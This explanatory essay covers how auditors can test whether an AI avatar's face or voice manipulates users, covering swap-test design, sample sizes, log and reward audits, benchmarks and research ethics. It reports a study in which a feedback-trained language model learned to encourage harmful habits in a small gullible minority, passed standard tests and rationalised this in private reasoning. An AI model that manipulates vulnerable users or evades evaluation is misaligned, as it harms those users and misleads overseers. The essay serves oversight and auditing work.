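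In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions on policy. People were less likely to side with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt. The model may have used these appeals mostly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that the appeals backfire.

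Counting design features is useful for choosing what to test and for enforcing rules that ban a design regardless of its effect. An auditor could also use the levels of deception that Babel and colleagues propose to record how human a machine claims to be. But an auditor has to run an experiment to find out whether a face or voice influences people.

### A swap test, step by step

A swap test of the bank's avatar could work as follows:

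1. Fix the words. The auditor records the avatar's advice in advance so that everybody receives the same text. With a live language model, a friendlier face might lead people to ask different questions and get different answers.
2. Vary the presentation. The auditor prepares two versions that differ in one feature, such as a neutral and a confident voice, and checks with separate listeners that they hear the difference.
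3. Include good and bad advice. Financial experts confirm which is which, and both need to sound plausible.
4. Assign people to a version at random.
5. Record what people do, preferably with some of their own money at stake.
6. Compare how often each group follows the good advice and the bad advice.

The Mandarin voice experiment by Zhang and colleagues followed several of these steps. The researchers kept the wording nearly the same and first played the voices to 24 other listeners. The listeners picked the intended manner out of six options 72% of the time, but could tell a normal version from an exaggerated one only 56% of the time (guessing would give 50%). *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a similar check for text, in which coders read 150 chatbot messages, 51 of them with a scripted dark pattern, and identified those that seemed to contain one.

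However, all the factual claims in Zhang and colleagues' question-answering task were false. The authoritative voice made people accept more of them, but it might also have made people accept more true claims. Unless an experiment includes good advice as well as bad, an auditor can't tell whether a voice makes people more trusting or worse at spotting errors.

The hypothetical results below show why this matters.

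| Result | Follow good advice | Follow bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Confident voice, people comply more | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Confident voice, people judge worse | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Confident voice, people judge better | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

The confident voice is clearly harmful if it makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. If it only makes them follow all advice more often, its effect depends on the quality of the advice. It raises the share of correct decisions from 69% to 77% when nine in ten recommendations are good, but lowers it from 63% to 59% when only three in ten are. The auditor therefore also needs to know how often the real avatar gives bad advice.

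### How many people a swap test needs

Small effects require large experiments. Suppose 50% of people follow bad advice from the neutral voice, and the auditor wants to be able to detect an increase to 55%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates, 0.50 and 0.55. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the voice has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group.

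The difference is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Compliance rises from 50% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 70% | 90 |
| 60% | 380 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 52.5% | 6,260 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

By this formula, an experiment with 22 people per group, like the one on the height of a service table, could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached about 86%. Even Akbulut and colleagues averaged only about 370 people per condition in each of their nine experiments, enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points but not five, although they gained precision by combining data from different countries.

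An auditor can recruit fewer people by having each person make several decisions. Ten decisions from one person provide less information than single decisions from ten people, because some people tend to say yes to everything. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, ten of them provide as much information as about 3.6 independent decisions, and the auditor needs about 440 people per group instead of 1,560.

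It is harder to show that a voice increases compliance with bad advice more than with good advice, because the auditor has to compare two differences. If each person received only one piece of advice, detecting a gap of five percentage points between those differences would take about 3,100 people in each of four groups. Giving everyone both kinds of advice would usually require fewer people.

### Repeated use, preregistration and varied populations

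Even a large experiment can mislead if it lasts ten minutes and people use the product every day. The novelty of a face may wear off, as the advantage of a robot tutor did within weeks, and people may learn to ignore a confident voice that is often wrong. But the influence could also grow as users become attached to the avatar. An auditor should measure how often users follow bad advice at the start and again after several weeks. The auditor should also count the people who stop using the product, because the avatar would seem better than it was if only satisfied users remained.

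Preregistration means publishing the main outcome, the number of participants and the analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick which outcomes to emphasize after seeing the results. An experiment on appearance can measure trust, liking, purchases and much else. If a face had no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level, and a researcher could report that one as an effect. A company that wants to show its design has no influence might instead emphasize the outcomes that did not change.

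Results from one group of people, or on one topic, may not apply to another. Zhang and colleagues' participants were 36 Chinese people with an average age of 23, recruited through personal contacts. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on every outcome in all three of their topics (policy, health and investments), mostly between India and the other two countries. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though the conversation was less likely to strengthen their beliefs. The model was also much more effective on investments than on health. An auditor should therefore test a banking avatar on people like the bank's customers while they make financial decisions.

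### When an average hides the effect

An ordinary swap test gives everyone in a group the same presentation, so it can miss the added influence an adaptive system gets by matching faces to users, as in the earlier example of the two faces.

The effect can be even harder to find when only a few people are susceptible. Suppose a hurt expression raises agreement from 50% to 80% among 2% of customers and has no effect on anyone else. The overall rate rises by only 0.6 points, and detecting that would take nearly 109,000 people per group. If the auditor knew which customers were susceptible, about 36 of them per group would be enough.

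In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a language model can learn to single out such a minority. They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users liked being encouraged in harmful habits such as drug use, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

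Such models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before the training. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations helped somewhat but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment involved only text and simulated users, so it doesn't show that a system would learn to use a face to target people. But the training method isn't specific to text, and a system that could choose its expression might learn to look hurt only with people who respond to it.

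An auditor who opened a few test accounts could easily miss this. If 2% of users see the hurt look, there is a 67% chance that it won't appear on any of 20 randomly chosen accounts, and a 13% chance even with 100 accounts. It might never appear on new accounts with no history.

### Auditing the logs and the reward

An auditor of an adaptive system needs a record of every presentation it showed. Each entry should include the time, the face and voice, the user data that influenced the choice, the software version and what the user did next. For a speech model, the company could log pitch, speed and pauses rather than just the name of the preset voice, because the tone changes from sentence to sentence. Zhang and colleagues took such measurements of their recordings, and these can differ even when listeners don't notice.

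The log should also include the probability with which the system chose each presentation. Suppose the system shows a certain type of customer the friendly face 90% of the time and the plain face 10% of the time. To estimate how all such customers would have reacted to the plain face, the auditor can count each one who saw it ten times. In general, the estimated rate of agreement with a face is:

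(1/n) × Σ Rᵢ/pᵢ

The sum covers the users who saw that face, and n is the number of all users. Rᵢ is 1 if user i agreed and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that the system would show user i that face. The method fails if the system never shows some users the plain face, and the estimate is unreliable if it rarely shows it to them.

A more dependable approach is to give a small, random share of users a randomly chosen presentation and compare them with users whose presentation the system chose. If users in the second group agree more often, the system's choices have increased agreement, but possibly only because it stopped using a face that nobody liked. A third group of users, who all see the single most effective face, would show how much of the gain comes from matching faces to people. The auditor should also compare returns, complaints and regretted purchases, because more agreement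 isn't necessarily bad for customers.

Next, the auditor can check which groups get which faces, such as whether the stern one appears more often to older customers or to people who have just missed a payment. With hundreds of facts about each user, some patterns will appear by chance, so the auditor should look for patterns in one half of the data and confirm them in the other. Most importantly, the auditor should check whether the system chooses a particular face for people who then accept bad offers.

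The auditor also has to examine the reward, including the code that calculates it, because a harmless description can be misleading. Williams and colleagues rewarded their model only for user satisfaction, and it learned to manipulate users without being told to. If the developer uses a model to score conversations, the auditor can run a swap test on it by giving it the same conversation with different faces. A higher score for the hurt face would mean that training favours that face, whatever the company's policy is. JD.com's model for predicting shoppers' clicks would be easy to test this way.

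Asking the AI system to explain its choices is less reliable. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in private, the models mostly justified whatever behaviour had earned high rewards.

### Benchmarks test words, not faces

A benchmark is a standard set of tests that allows researchers to compare AI systems. Several recent ones cover manipulative or human-like behaviour:

- *DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for dark patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking.
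- *DeceptionBench* (2025) examines deception and the reasoning behind it in settings such as healthcare.
- *PersuSafety* (2025) tests whether models refuse to persuade people by unethical means.
- *OpenDeception* (2026) uses simulated conversations to measure the risk of deception.
- A 2025 test by Ibrahim and colleagues measures human-like behaviour over several turns of a conversation.

All of these evaluate what a model writes, and none tests whether its face or voice influences anyone. *SusBench* (2025) covers visual design, with 313 tasks on 55 real websites, but it tests whether AI agents and people can avoid a website's dark patterns. The AI is therefore a potential target of the influence rather than its source. OpenAI's tests of its voice model for emotional reliance are more relevant, but the published scores don't separate the tone of voice from the words.

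To benchmark presentation, an auditor could make the same request to a system from many accounts with different histories and measure how much its face and voice vary. The auditor could also check whether they change after a refusal. This would show how the system varies its presentation, but not whether that influences people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks alone can't measure manipulation because its success depends on how a person responds.

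### Simulated users and their limits

Researchers often use a language model to simulate users. Simulated users are cheap, can't be harmed, and can have any personality or history, so they suit the tests just described. An auditor could create a thousand customers who seem lonely, hurried or confused and see which faces the avatar shows them.

Simulated users are much less suitable for measuring how people react. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with real people, probably because the simulated users behaved differently. Williams and colleagues had to use a second model to simulate some of their users because the first wasn't realistic enough. The problem is likely to be worse for faces and voices. A simulated user that reads only a transcript wouldn't respond to the voice. The study of sarcastic speech found that one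 that hears the voice may not judge it as people do.

An auditor could use simulated users to search thousands of combinations of faces, voices and user histories for suspicious behaviour, and then test the most worrying combinations on people.

### Access and privacy

Without the company's help, outsiders can inspect an app, run a swap test on a copy of the avatar, and perhaps alter the real one. *SusBench* inserted dark patterns into live websites by changing the page's code, and an auditor might replace an avatar's face in a similar way. But Rauh and colleagues couldn't always tell whether a design or a model had produced what they saw, and Brigham and colleagues limited their study to what users can see. Only the company can provide the logs, the reward and a randomly assigned comparison group.

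Companies can do all of this themselves. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their employer's model and published their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the experiments. But a company auditing its own avatar could choose an easy test or withhold an unfavorable result, so an outside auditor should be able to choose the tests and publish the results.

The logs would help anyone who wanted to exploit customers, because they record which expression overcame each customer's doubts. Recordings of voices and faces could also identify people. To reduce these risks, the auditor could work on the company's computers, remove names and take away only totals, while the company deletes the detailed records after a fixed period. Some checks conflict with privacy more directly. For example, testing whether an avatar treats disabled customers differently requires knowing who is disabled.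 Volunteers could give the auditor this information without the company seeing it.

Inspectors also need to protect themselves. Rauh and colleagues used factory-reset phones and replaced their own voices with synthetic clips. When an app asked for a photograph to create a companion, Brigham and colleagues uploaded a screenshot of the app.

### The ethics of trying to manipulate people

In a swap test with bad advice, researchers try to mislead some of the participants. Telling participants the experiment's exact purpose in advance would make them wary and could spoil the result. Researchers therefore usually ask for consent to a vaguer description, let people withdraw at any time and explain everything afterwards. Before the test begins, an ethics committee should decide whether what researchers are likely to learn justifies the deception.

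Akbulut and colleagues reduced the harm by inventing the investment funds, supplements and charities. Participants believed they could give up part of a real bonus, so the choice had a cost, but nobody could lose their savings or take a harmful pill. At the end, they watched a video explaining the experiment and had to pass a quiz on it. A quiz is a good safeguard in an experiment that uses false information, since people may otherwise leave believing what they heard.

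Using imaginary stakes to protect participants makes the results less realistic. People may follow an avatar's advice about an imaginary fund more readily than advice about their own pension, or think about it less carefully. The ethical problem is greatest for people who are grieving, lonely or confused, because they may be the most susceptible and an experiment could do them the most harm.

For these users, an auditor could start with the records of what the system has already done. If the auditor finds signs of a problem, the company could give a random half of these users a plain presentation and leave the other half with the usual one. The difference between the groups would measure the influence of the presentation, and nobody would face more pressure than before. The auditor should decide in advance what level of harm would end the experiment and move everyone to the plain version,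 because it would be wrong to keep exposing people to a harmful design just to measure the harm more precisely.
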